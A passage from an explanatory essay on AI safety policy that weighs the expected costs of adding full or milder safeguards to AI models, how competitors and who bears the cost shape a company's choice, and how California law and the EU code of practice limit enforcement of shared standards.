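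This holds only if the milder safeguards are reasonably effective. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, the total at a 30% chance of danger would be $2.8 billion, and full safeguards would be the safer choice. It also depends on what other companies do. If 60% of the harm would happen anyway through competitors' models, one company's full safeguards would be better than doing nothing only when the chance of danger was above 25%, instead of 10%. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to argue for industry-wide rules.

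The totals also don't show who pays. At a 10% chance, doing nothing and adding full safeguards both cost $1 billion, but the public bears the whole cost of doing nothing, while the company and its customers bear the cost of the safeguards. A company that counts only its own costs will prefer to do nothing, and ambiguous evidence makes that choice easier to defend.

Current law does little to correct this. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, as Stelling and colleagues note, but not for missing a shared industry standard. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less or writing more vaguely. Anterola and colleagues think regulators could eventually enforce common minimums through the EU's code of practice or a successor to the Californian law, but no existing body has that power.
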